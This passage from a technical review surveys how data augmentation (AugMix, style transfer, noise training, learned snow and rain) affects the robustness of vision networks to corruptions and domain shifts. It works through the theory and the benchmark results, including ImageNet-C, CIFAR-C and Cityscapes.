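Tests on real data partly agree with the theory. The task in the Camelyon17 dataset is to find tumours in microscope images of tissue, and the training images come from three hospitals. Stain colour differs between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the disease. Without augmentation, accuracy on images from a new hospital was 65.2%. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard alterations, raised it to 75.3%, and randomly varying the stain colour raised it to 90.5%. RandAugment can also alter colours,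 so it may have partly randomised the stain too. In BirdCalls, a set of sound recordings, the score on new microphones rose from 27.8% to 37.8% when the researchers pasted bird calls onto other recordings from the same region. The best of the other methods reached 31.8%.

However, less than half of these gains came from keeping the informative setting. When Gao and colleagues pasted bird calls onto recordings from any region, which removes the habitat clue, the score was still 33.7%. For the wildlife cameras, unrestricted pasting raised the score from 30.2% to 34.7%, and restricting it to cameras that had recorded the same species added another 1.8 points. The gain from augmentation is also smaller when the network starts with better pretraining. With CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and text, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 96.0% without augmentation and 97.1% with the stain variation.

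None of the three datasets tests weather. Rain appears only in BirdCalls, as background sound, and is treated as informative there because the level of rainfall in a recording is a clue to the habitat.

### A snowy road

For a robot, a domain could be one drive, with its own place, day and camera settings. Suppose the network has to find the road, and a snow-covered road still has the label "road", as in ACDC. The tint and brightness of the snow are spurious features because they depend on the sky and the camera, and so are flakes in the air, which can appear anywhere in the picture. If all the snowy training photographs come from one town, the network may associate bluish snow with that town's narrow streets. Wheel tracks and snowbanks also differ from drive to drive, but they show where the road runs in any town.

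A targeted augmentation for this task would vary the tint, the brightness and the falling flakes but keep the tracks and banks. Mirroring and cropping don't break the link between the tint and the town. A crude simulator that paints the whole road an even white removes the tracks, which are useful for the task.

Some features are harder to classify. If fewer people cycle in snow, white ground is informative because it helps to predict that a blurred shape is not a cyclist. Adding snow to summer photographs doesn't reproduce this drop in cyclists (a label shift), so it weakens the link between white ground and the absence of cyclists. This is a loss in the theory, which is based on average error, but it could benefit the few people who do cycle in snow.

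Two assumptions of the linear model fail in bad weather. The first is that object features have the same distribution in every domain, but heavy snow covers a car and fog fades it. Randomising the setting doesn't help the network recognise a half-hidden car. The theorems also assume that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, which isn't true of a blizzard if every training drive took place in clear weather. This second failure is less serious for purely spurious features, because the model gives them zero weight and even an extreme tint doesn't change its prediction.

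By this theory, anyone collecting images would gain much more from a hundred frames of each of a hundred storms than from ten thousand frames of one snowstorm. The total is the same, but all the frames from one storm belong to a single domain.

### Flat minima and coverage

Gao and colleagues' method requires someone to decide which features are spurious. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) aim to cover nearly any augmentation and any distribution shift with a theory about the network's weights. Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights from which small adjustments no longer lower the training error. At a flat minimum, the error stays low when the weights change a little, while at a sharp one it rises quickly. Earlier research had linked flat minima to lower error on new data.

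Their main condition is coverage. For some radius r above zero, the augmentation must satisfy

P(x + δ | x) > 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where P is the probability density of the altered images made from x. In other words, the program must be able to produce every image within distance r of the original. Yoo and Yoon then connect images to weights. For small changes, a network's output responds almost linearly, so each small change to the image has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights. A network that makes no error anywhere within r of its training images therefore also makes none when its weights move by up to r/K, where K depends on how strongly the output responds to pixels and to weights. The values they measured on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, give a K of about 263. They conclude that the sharpest error-free minimum with augmentation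 is at least as flat as the sharpest without it.

From this they derive an upper bound on the error under a distribution shift. With probability at least 1 − q,

error on T < error on augmented training images + ½ Div(S, T) + maxₖ √( vₖ log(N/vₖ)/N + log(M/q)/N )

S is the source, the unaltered training distribution, and T is the target, the images the network receives in use. Div measures the distance between the two. N is the number of training samples. The proof divides the space of all possible weights into M cells, and vₖ measures how complicated the networks in cell k can be. M equals (width of the space ÷ flat radius)^d, rounded up, where d is the number of weights. A larger r increases the flat radius, which reduces the number of cells and lowers the bound.

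For networks of a realistic size, the last term alone is greater than 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound is uninformative. With a million weights, 50,000 images and a weight space only twice as wide as the flat region, log M is about 693,000 and the square root is at least 3.7. The theorem can suggest whether coverage should raise or lower the error, but it can't predict the size of the error.

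Most augmentations also fail the coverage condition if it is taken literally. A fog program with two random settings, density and colour, can produce only a two-dimensional sheet of images from each photograph. Even a small CIFAR photograph has 3,072 pixel values, which makes it a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a sheet fills none of the volume around that point. Noise that varies independently in every pixel does fill it. In their experiments, Yoo and Yoon measure a weaker property than coverage, the share of altered copies that end up close to the original.

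The comparison covers five augmentations. AugMix blends several altered versions of a photograph, PixMix blends other pictures into it, and RandAugment is the generic method from the Camelyon17 test. DeepAugment and StyleAugment change a photograph's style with image-to-image networks. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Corrupted" refers to CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 synthetic corruptions at five severities, and PACS is a test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes.

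| Augmentation | Copies within distance 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | Clean | Corrupted | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8 | 41.0 | 79.8 |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 70.4 | 57.4 | 82.1 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 74.2 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 74.7 | 64.9 | 79.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 49.3 | 37.7 | 64.4 |
| StyleAugment | 0 | 38.8 | 29.1 | 83.7 |

Yoo and Yoon read their results as strong support for the theory. Of the five augmentations they tested, the three that leave at least some copies close to the original gave flatter minima on all three measures and higher accuracy on corrupted images, and the other two did not. On CIFAR-100, the pattern held for three other types of network.

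The number of altered copies close to the original predicts robustness much less well. PixMix places far fewer copies near the original than AugMix, yet it did better on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to larger photographs, AugMix had the most close copies but lowered the error only from 69.37% to 69.34%, while PixMix lowered it to 61.5%. DeepAugment also leaves copies close to the original on ImageNet, and it had the lowest ImageNet-C error, at 56.7%. On PACS, StyleAugment scored highest with no close copies. It changes the style of a picture, and PACS tests changes of style, so resemblance to the tested change may have mattered more than coverage.

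DeepAugment scored badly on corrupted images mainly because it had already reduced accuracy on clean ones. It kept 76% of its clean accuracy on the corrupted images, compared with 72% for RandAugment and 63% without augmentation. Neither DeepAugment nor StyleAugment leaves copies close to the original, yet combining them gave 46.5% accuracy on corrupted images, 5.5 points better than no augmentation, which the theory doesn't explain.

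We learn little from the tests with adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error. When the attack limited how much each pixel could change, error was between 98% and 100% in every case. When it limited the total change, PixMix lowered error from 77.7% to 65.2% on CIFAR-10, an image set with ten classes, but raised it from 57.9% to 63.6% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

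### Fog and the distance term

Even with unlimited training images, the bound would keep the term ½ Div(S, T). Yoo and Yoon define it through

Div(S, T) = 2 · sup |P_S(A) − P_T(A)|, over all sets of images A

Half of this is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance is large for thick fog, because foggy images are then easy to tell from clear ones. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of clear images and 99% of foggy ones, and let A be the images it judges to be clear. Then A has probability 0.99 under the clear distribution and 0.01 under the foggy one, so the distance is at least 0.98. With a distance this large, the bound allows the network to be wrong on nearly every foggy image.

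A network won't necessarily fail when the bound guarantees nothing. Many of the corrupted images in CIFAR-100-C are just as easy to tell from clean ones, yet PixMix raised accuracy on them by 24 points.

Div compares the target with the unaltered source, which is more awkward for weather training. Adding simulated fog to the training set doesn't change this term, however realistic the fog is. In this theory, altered copies help by surrounding the clear photograph, and their resemblance to the target makes no difference.

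A simpler argument does depend on how closely the altered images resemble real bad weather. Suppose half of the images come from clear weather and half from exactly the kind of fog the robot will meet. The average error on this mixture is the mean of the error in clear weather and the error in fog, so the error in fog can be at most twice the average. A network that is wrong on 5% of new images from the mixture is wrong on at most 10% of the foggy ones. This bound holds for any network, whether or not training reached a flat minimum.

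With simulated fog, the guarantee needs an extra term for the distance between simulated and real fog. If that distance is again total variation, it may also be close to 1, because a classifier could distinguish simulated images from real ones by their tint or by the clear background that Mohamed and Huang noticed. Total variation includes every detectable difference, even those that don't affect whether the network recognises a car. A useful distance would include only the differences that change the network's answers, and estimating those requires photographs of real fog.

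## Laboratory experiments on which augmentations help against which corruptions

None of these theories predicts which alteration will protect a network against which kind of damage, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Most use ImageNet-C or one of its smaller relatives. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of every picture. They sort the corruptions into four groups:

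- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (stray pixels of the wrong colour)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

All of these are pixel filters. The fog is a random cloud pattern and doesn't depend on distance. The blurs don't either, unlike those in Kar and colleagues' 3D Common Corruptions.

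Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in their test, because a network trained on them appears more robust than it is. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in saturation.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

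CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

Suppose a network misclassifies 40, 45, 52, 60 and 73% of images at the five severities of fog, for a total of 270. AlexNet's errors in fog average 81.9%, for a total of 409.5, so the network's CE for fog is 270/409.5, or 66%. If its errors for brightness add up to 161 and AlexNet's to 282.5, its CE for brightness is 57%. With only these two corruptions, the mCE would be the average of the two CEs, 61.5%.

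These two CE values are ResNet-50's, and its mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7%. Because AlexNet's error rates are so high, that mCE means ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of the images on average. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet fails less often. Cutting the error rate by ten points lowers the CE by 18 points for brightness but by only 11 for impulse noise.

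A network may have a low mCE only because it is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative version, which subtracts the error on clean images before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105% on it, so corruption lowered its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. The choice of network also matters, since ResNeXt-101, a larger design, had an mCE of 62.2% without any special augmentation. An ordinary ResNet-50 with a clean error of 23.9% has an mCE of 76.7% in one paper and 80.6% in another, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.

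### Noise

Adding noise is the simplest augmentation, but at first it seemed to work poorly. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a related method that trains a network to produce similar outputs for a photograph and a noisy copy. They used uniform noise of at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the mCE got worse at every setting.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that much stronger noise works better. They continued training an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with noise in half of each batch. For each noisy image, they added a random number from a Gaussian distribution to every pixel value and clipped the results to the range 0 to 1. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, half the distance from black to white.

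This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. However, three of the 15 test corruptions are noise, so training covered part of the test. On the other twelve, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. These averages imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from about 27% to about 59%, so the method helps much more against noise than against other corruptions.

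Rusak and colleagues also tried choosing the strength at random from the five values that the test uses for Gaussian noise. Accuracy on noise rose further, to about 65%, but accuracy on the other corruptions fell to 45.2%.

Bishop's smoothness penalty can't explain these gains, because its derivation assumes weak noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 must hide some of the fine detail that separates similar classes, which makes some labels doubtful. The clean half of each batch is meant to protect accuracy on clean images, and it seems to have done so.

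In a further experiment, a small second network learned the distribution of pixel noise that made the classifier fail most often. The classifier then trained on that noise, and the two networks continued to train in turns. Part of each batch contained noise from earlier stages to keep the classifier robust to it. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 51.1%, or 47.7% excluding the noise corruptions. Allowing the noise to form patterns across blocks of 3 × 3 pixels helped with the snow corruption, probably because the patterns look a little like snowflakes.

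Adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small changes chosen to cause the most error, lowered accuracy on corrupted images. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below ordinary training. Rusak and colleagues found the largest losses in fog and contrast, so resistance to adversarial attacks is evidently a poor guide to resistance to fog. The network's clean accuracy was also about 15 points lower, which accounts for much of the difference on ImageNet-C.

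### Style transfer

Style transfer repaints a photograph with the colours and textures of a painting but keeps the outlines of objects. A network trained on such pictures has to rely on shape instead of texture, and shape should survive many corruptions better.

A fast version called AdaIN appears in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025). An encoder network turns the photograph and the painting into sets of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where certain patterns occur. For each map, AdaIN replaces the photograph's mean and standard deviation with the painting's:

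AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Here c is the photograph's map, s is the painting's, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the photograph's map has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the painting's has mean 5 and standard deviation 3, a value of 4 becomes 11. The value is still two standard deviations above the mean, so the pattern stays in the same place. A decoder network then turns the maps back into a picture.

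Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and stylised photographs lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) later reported the method's results for each corruption. The corruption error fell from 86% to 74% for snow and by 10 to 12 points for the three kinds of noise. It did not change for brightness and rose slightly for zoom blur. The error on clean photographs rose from 23.9% to 27.2%.

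### AugMix

AugMix applies ordinary image operations, such as rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels). Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur, brightness and contrast so that the training would not overlap with the test. For each photograph, the program works as follows:

1. It picks between one and three operations at random and applies them one after another. It does this three times, starting from the original each time, which gives three altered pictures.
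2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and averages the pictures with these weights.
3. It draws a random number m between 0 and 1 and blends a share m of the original with a share 1 − m of the average.
4. It repeats the process for a second altered copy, and the network processes the original and both copies.

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and m = 0.4, the blended picture is 40% original and 30%, 18% and 12% of the three altered pictures. A long series of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and blending limits how much the blended picture differs from the original.

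The training error has two parts:

error = L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

L is the usual error for the original photograph and its label y. The p's are the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the two copies, and λ sets the weight of the second part. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three answers differ. To calculate it, the program averages the three sets of probabilities to get M, and then averages their divergences from M:

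JS = ⅓ · [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)]

where KL(p, M) is the sum of p · log(p/M) over the classes. Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "car" 90% for the original, 90% for one copy and 30% for the other. The average is 70% and JS is about 0.19. If all three answers agreed, it would be 0.

The label y therefore applies only to the clean photograph. The network just has to give similar predictions for the altered copies, and it can also reduce JS by becoming less sure of its prediction for the original. This is milder than training on every altered copy with a hard label, but it can still make the network overconfident.

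Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. With ordinary training, their network's error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9%. Applying random operations without blending lowered it to 17.0%, adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from variety in the training images.

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The CE fell by 21 points for contrast and 18 for motion blur, but only by 8 for fog and 7 for brightness. Motion blur may have improved so much because a blend of slightly shifted copies looks rather like a smeared photograph. Rusak and colleagues also point out that posterised pictures resemble JPEG damage, so the training augmentations and test corruptions are not completely separate.

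AugMix and training with strong noise help against different corruptions. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, AugMix was more accurate on the twelve corruptions other than noise, at 50.4% against 47.1% for noise training. On noise, the averages imply about 40% for AugMix and 59% for noise training. A robot with a poor sensor in dim light would therefore need different training from one that shakes on rough ground.

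AugMix also reduced the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0% to 8.5%, averaged over four networks.

### PixMix and DeepAugment

Two later methods make stranger pictures. PixMix blends a photograph with fractals and with images that show what a network's internal features respond to. DeepAugment distorts the features inside its image-to-image network, which gives the photograph odd colours, textures and smears.

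On ImageNet-C, both did much better than AugMix in Yoo and Yoon's tests. DeepAugment looks less useful for small images. When Siedel and colleagues added it to AugMix, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 86.6% to 88.7%. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, while clean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.7%.

### Combinations in 2025

The ImageNet-C scores above are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older networks and from methods tested one at a time. Siedel and colleagues combine three ways to vary the training images. An image generator supplies a million synthetic pictures of the benchmark's classes, each labeled with the class it was meant to show. AdaIN gives some of the original and synthetic pictures styles taken from 1,000 paintings. TrivialAugment, a simpler relative of AugMix, applies randomly chosen standard operations.

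The number of images per training round stays the same, so synthetic images replace some of the originals instead of adding to them. Replacing about half worked best. Siedel and colleagues also added noise and erased random patches to get their highest scores on the two CIFAR tests. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted images, and NoisyMix is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

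| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.55 | 48.11 | 24.67 |
| NoisyMix | 92.80 | 72.78 | 41.31 |
| Siedel and colleagues | 93.54 | 74.90 | 50.15 |

The abstract gives 50.86% for TinyImageNet-C, but the detailed results give 50.15%. With either figure, the lead over NoisyMix is under one point on the easiest test and about nine points on the hardest.

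The synthetic pictures contributed less than the title suggests. On CIFAR-100-C, TrivialAugment alone raised accuracy from 48.8% to 65.9%. Adding style transfer brought it to 70.1%, and adding the synthetic pictures brought it to 71.6%. The pictures helped more on TinyImageNet-C, where they added 3.6 points. TrivialAugment uses the same operations as the older AutoAugment, including the brightness and contrast changes that AugMix's designers removed. Siedel and colleagues excluded the test's types of noise but don't mention excluding these changes, so part of the gain may come from training on corruptions similar to those in the test.

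Adding more augmentation did not always help. Mixup and its relative CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, work well with standard operations, but adding them to this method lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C, 2.5 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.7 on TinyImageNet-C. They also lowered accuracy on clean images. AugMix's consistency term triples the number of images the network has to process, yet it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10-C and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C. Noise with random erasing helped on both CIFAR tests but not on TinyImageNet-C.

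Realism was also a poor predictor of robustness. Researchers often judge synthetic pictures by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far their feature statistics lie from those of real photographs. Stylising half of the synthetic CIFAR-100 pictures raised this distance from 3.3 to about 13, yet accuracy on corrupted images was highest at about that share. Siedel and colleagues think that style transfer hides the generator's unrealistic textures while keeping its good shapes.

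These results should be applied to robots with caution. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the results are the best of three runs. Style transfer also more than doubles the time each round of training takes. Pretraining may matter more than these augmentations. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored 54.6% on TinyImageNet-C without the special augmentation, more than the smaller network scored with all of it. The full method raised the transformer's score to 62.0%. However, TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the transformer's pretraining was unusually relevant to this test.

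### Learned snow and rain on traffic signs

All of these methods prepare a network for weather indirectly. An alternative is to learn how snow and rain change a picture and apply those same changes to the training images. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Snow to Rain*, using small pictures of 14 types of traffic sign with snow or rain applied at five severities.

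Their generator G takes a clean picture x and a code z, which controls how the weather looks, and produces a snowy or rainy version. Training then aims to minimise

average over the training images of max L(f(G(x, z)), y), with the maximum over z

where f is the classifier. In other words, the classifier should do well even in the version of the weather that it finds hardest. Finding that version exactly is impractical, so Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compare three shortcuts. The cheapest picks one z at random. The second tries ten and keeps the worst, and the third starts from one z and makes it harder in ten steps.

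In the heaviest snow, all three reached about 76% accuracy when they had trained on heavy snow. Ordinary training stayed below 70%, and AugMix fell to about 55%. Heavy rain was more difficult:

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training | 54.0% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Learned rain, random z | 59.2% |
| Learned rain, worst of ten | 59.5% |
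| Learned rain, ten steps | 62.8% |

The random version beat clean training by only 1.3 points here. It had a clearer advantage in how closely confidence matched accuracy, with a gap of 20 to 22% for the learned methods and over 30% for clean training.

Generators that imitated mild rain gave better accuracy in the heaviest rain than those that imitated heavier rain, at 66.1% for the random version and 70.2% for the ten-step version. Heavy rain may hide so much of a small sign that the label no longer fits the picture, which would make milder rain better for training. For snow, however, training at the higher severity gave slightly better results in the heaviest conditions.

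Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend the random version as the best compromise because it takes about a tenth as much work as the generator and, they say, loses no statistically significant amount of accuracy. That is true for snow, but for rain the random version is significantly less accurate (66.1% against 70.2%, p = 0.016).

The comparison puts AugMix at a disadvantage. Its copies were trained with the original label but without the consistency term, and the classifier had only four layers. The missing term is unlikely to explain a drop to 29.7%, since removing it worsened AugMix's result on CIFAR-10-C by about two points. A more basic difference is that the generators learned the kind of weather they were tested on, at a chosen severity, while AugMix had no examples of it. The results therefore support imitating a condition that engineers know to expect, but they don't show that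 learned weather would protect a network against anything else.

### Detection on the road

A car's detector has to find many small objects, not just name the main one as a classifier does. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 corruptions to three detection datasets, including the Cityscapes street scenes. To measure the share of performance that remains, they divided the average AP across all corruptions and severities by the AP on clean images.

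When images were corrupted, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60% of its performance on the simple pictures of Pascal VOC but only 33% on Cityscapes, which has many small objects. A larger feature-extraction network improved results on corrupted images. More complex components for placing the boxes raised AP on clean images, but detectors still kept about 50% of their performance on corrupted COCO images, because later layers can't recover an object that the first layers lose.

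Michaelis and colleagues then added a stylised copy of every training image. Style transfer suits object detection because it doesn't move the objects, so the original bounding boxes remain correct.

| Training images | Cityscapes, clean AP | Cityscapes, corrupted AP | Thick simulated fog, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 |

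The detector gained 7.5 points in the densest fog setting of Foggy Cityscapes, which is encouraging because it had never trained on fog. The training barely reduced performance on clean street scenes, although clean AP on COCO fell from 36.3 to 34.6. On real photographs of rain, snow and night, the same training added at most one point of AP.

The size of the change in pixel values was a bad predictor of how much a corruption harmed detection. Fog and brightness changes alter almost every pixel but preserve local structure, and the detector still performed fairly well on them. Impulse noise alters few pixels but was much more harmful. Engineers who set the strength of an augmentation by how different the image looks may therefore train their models on the wrong images.

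AugMix is harder to transfer to detection or segmentation because a rotated or shifted car no longer lies under its original box, and a blend of three such copies has no single correct outline. Leaving out the geometric operations would solve this but also remove some of the variety that made AugMix work. Noise doesn't cause this problem, and style transfer causes a smaller one because it can blur thin objects.

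### Gains by type of corruption

The numbers in this table are reductions in corruption error on ImageNet-C, in points, calculated from the results in *AugMix* and averaged over each group of corruptions. "Photometric" covers brightness and contrast, and "weather" covers snow, frost and fog. "On average" marks effects known only as a mean over the twelve non-noise corruptions, and a dash marks a combination that the experiments above did not test. The table omits PixMix and DeepAugment because those experiments compare them only by overall scores.

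| Augmentation | Noise | Blur | Photometric | Synthetic weather | Clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Gaussian noise | gain | gain on average | gain on average | gain on average | −0.2 |
| Patches of uniform noise | gain (12) | gain (5) | gain (3) | gain (4), none in fog | −0.6 |
| Style transfer | gain (11) | gain (4), slight harm for zoom | gain (5), none for brightness | gain (8) | −3.3 |
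| AugMix | gain (14) | gain (14) | gain (14) | gain (9), but harm on traffic signs | +1.5 |
| AugMix with style transfer | gain (19) | gain (14) | gain (17) | gain (15) | −1.3 |
| Adversarial training | harm | harm on average | harm for contrast | harm in fog | about −15 |
| Learned snow or rain | – | – | – | gain in snow, smaller gain in rain | – |

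## Whether the gains extend to corruptions not imitated in training

An outdoor robot will eventually meet a condition that its training images didn't imitate, such as squashed insects on the lens or low sun through a dusty windscreen. Training on other conditions helps then only if the gains carry over. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that gains may not carry over even between uniform noise, which adds a random number to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels pure black or white, although the two look much alike to people.

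The networks were ResNet-50s that learned from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25%. One network trained on ordinary colour photographs, and each of eight others trained on a single alteration, such as blur, low contrast, rotation or one of the two kinds of noise. The specialised networks easily beat human observers on the alteration they had trained on. But on either kind of noise, every network trained without it did little better than guessing, including the one trained on the other kind of noise.

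Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on everything except one kind of noise. Both reached high accuracy on all the alterations they were trained on, so one network can learn them all. On the noise left out, accuracy was 11 to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Training from scratch probably doesn't explain the failure, because *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports the same failure in preliminary experiments that continued the training of existing networks.

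The uniform-noise images were also grey and had only 30% of their contrast, so they differed from the salt-and-pepper images in more than the type of noise. Other experiments found that robustness to one kind of noise does carry over to another. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that training with Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy on impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise, from 42% to 68%. The two experiments differ in the noise, its strength and the number of classes, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains their different results.

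### Fine detail and broad structure

Yin and colleagues studied why noise training helps against some corruptions but makes networks worse on others. They describe an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as edges and grain. Networks trained and tested on low frequencies alone, which look like blobs of colour, classified over 30% of ImageNet images correctly, and others reached 50% using only fine detail that people can barely see.

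Corruptions change different frequencies. The share of a corruption c that falls on fine detail is

‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²

where c(x) − x is the change to image x and H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs are strongest at low ones, so noise mostly drowns the fine detail. Blur removes fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change broad structure. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad structure, which is what fog alters.

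The percentage accuracies below fit this account. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, choosing its strength at random between zero and a maximum.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
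| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Rusak and colleagues, who left half of each batch clean, reported that training with noise raised average accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions. Such an average can hide a loss in fog. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results, average accuracy on the nine non-noise corruptions rose by about 0.3 points, even though accuracy in fog fell by ten.

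Two further tests by Yin and colleagues support the frequency account more directly. When they added noise made only of very broad patterns to CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. They also put filters in front of ordinary networks, and one that removed the broadest patterns raised ImageNet accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.8% in Gaussian noise.

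Yin and colleagues found that training with noise made of broad patterns reduced accuracy in fog, although by this reasoning it should have helped. Their "fog noise" had the same average strength as the fog corruption at every frequency but was otherwise random. Accuracy fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest, so matching a corruption's frequencies is not enough. Their explanation is that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad structure, which carries most of the information in a photograph. Another possible reason is that random blotches don't look like fog. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to obtain than robustness to noise.

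Training with a variety of image operations worked much better. AutoAugment applies a mixture of standard operations that a search program selected for accuracy on clean images. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.0% to 94.6% on the fog corruption and from 82.3% to 95.3% on the contrast corruption. Of the 15 corruptions, accuracy fell only on pixelation.

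Yin and colleagues also trained on all the corruptions they could apply except one, and tested on the one left out. This helped in 12 of 13 cases, which looks like the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found, but the gains varied greatly. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, but the training set still contained two similar corruptions, shot noise and speckle noise. Accuracy in fog rose by only 0.6 points. Yin and colleagues could not apply the snow corruption in training, so the training set contained few corruptions similar to fog.

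### Measuring resemblance

If gains depend on close relatives, engineers need a way to measure how close two alterations are. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, do this with the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network. For an image x, this layer produces a list of numbers, f̂(x), called features. The position of an alteration t is the average change it makes to them:

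f(t) = average over images x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Two alterations are close if they shift the features in the same direction by the same amount, even if they change quite different pixels.

An augmentation program produces many alterations, and only some may resemble a given corruption. The minimal sample distance (MSD) therefore uses the closest one:

MSD = min ‖f(a) − f_c‖, over all alterations a in the sample A

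Here A is the set of 100,000 random alterations from the program, and f_c is the corruption's average position over 100 random versions. Suppose there are only two features, the corruption lies at (3, 4), and a program has produced alterations at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−6, 0). The MSD is 1, the distance from the corruption to (3, 3). The average alteration lies at (−1, 1), which is 5 away from the corruption, so someone comparing averages would wrongly conclude that the program produces nothing similar to it.

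Mintun and colleagues tested the measure on the nine basic operations used in AugMix, five that move pixels and four that change colours. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of these operations. For each of 15 corruptions, they then compared the combinations' MSD to the corruption with the networks' error on it. The rank correlation is 1 if sorting the combinations by distance and by error gives the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90), motion blur (0.86), fog (0.68) and snow (0.65). It was low for the other three, which were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

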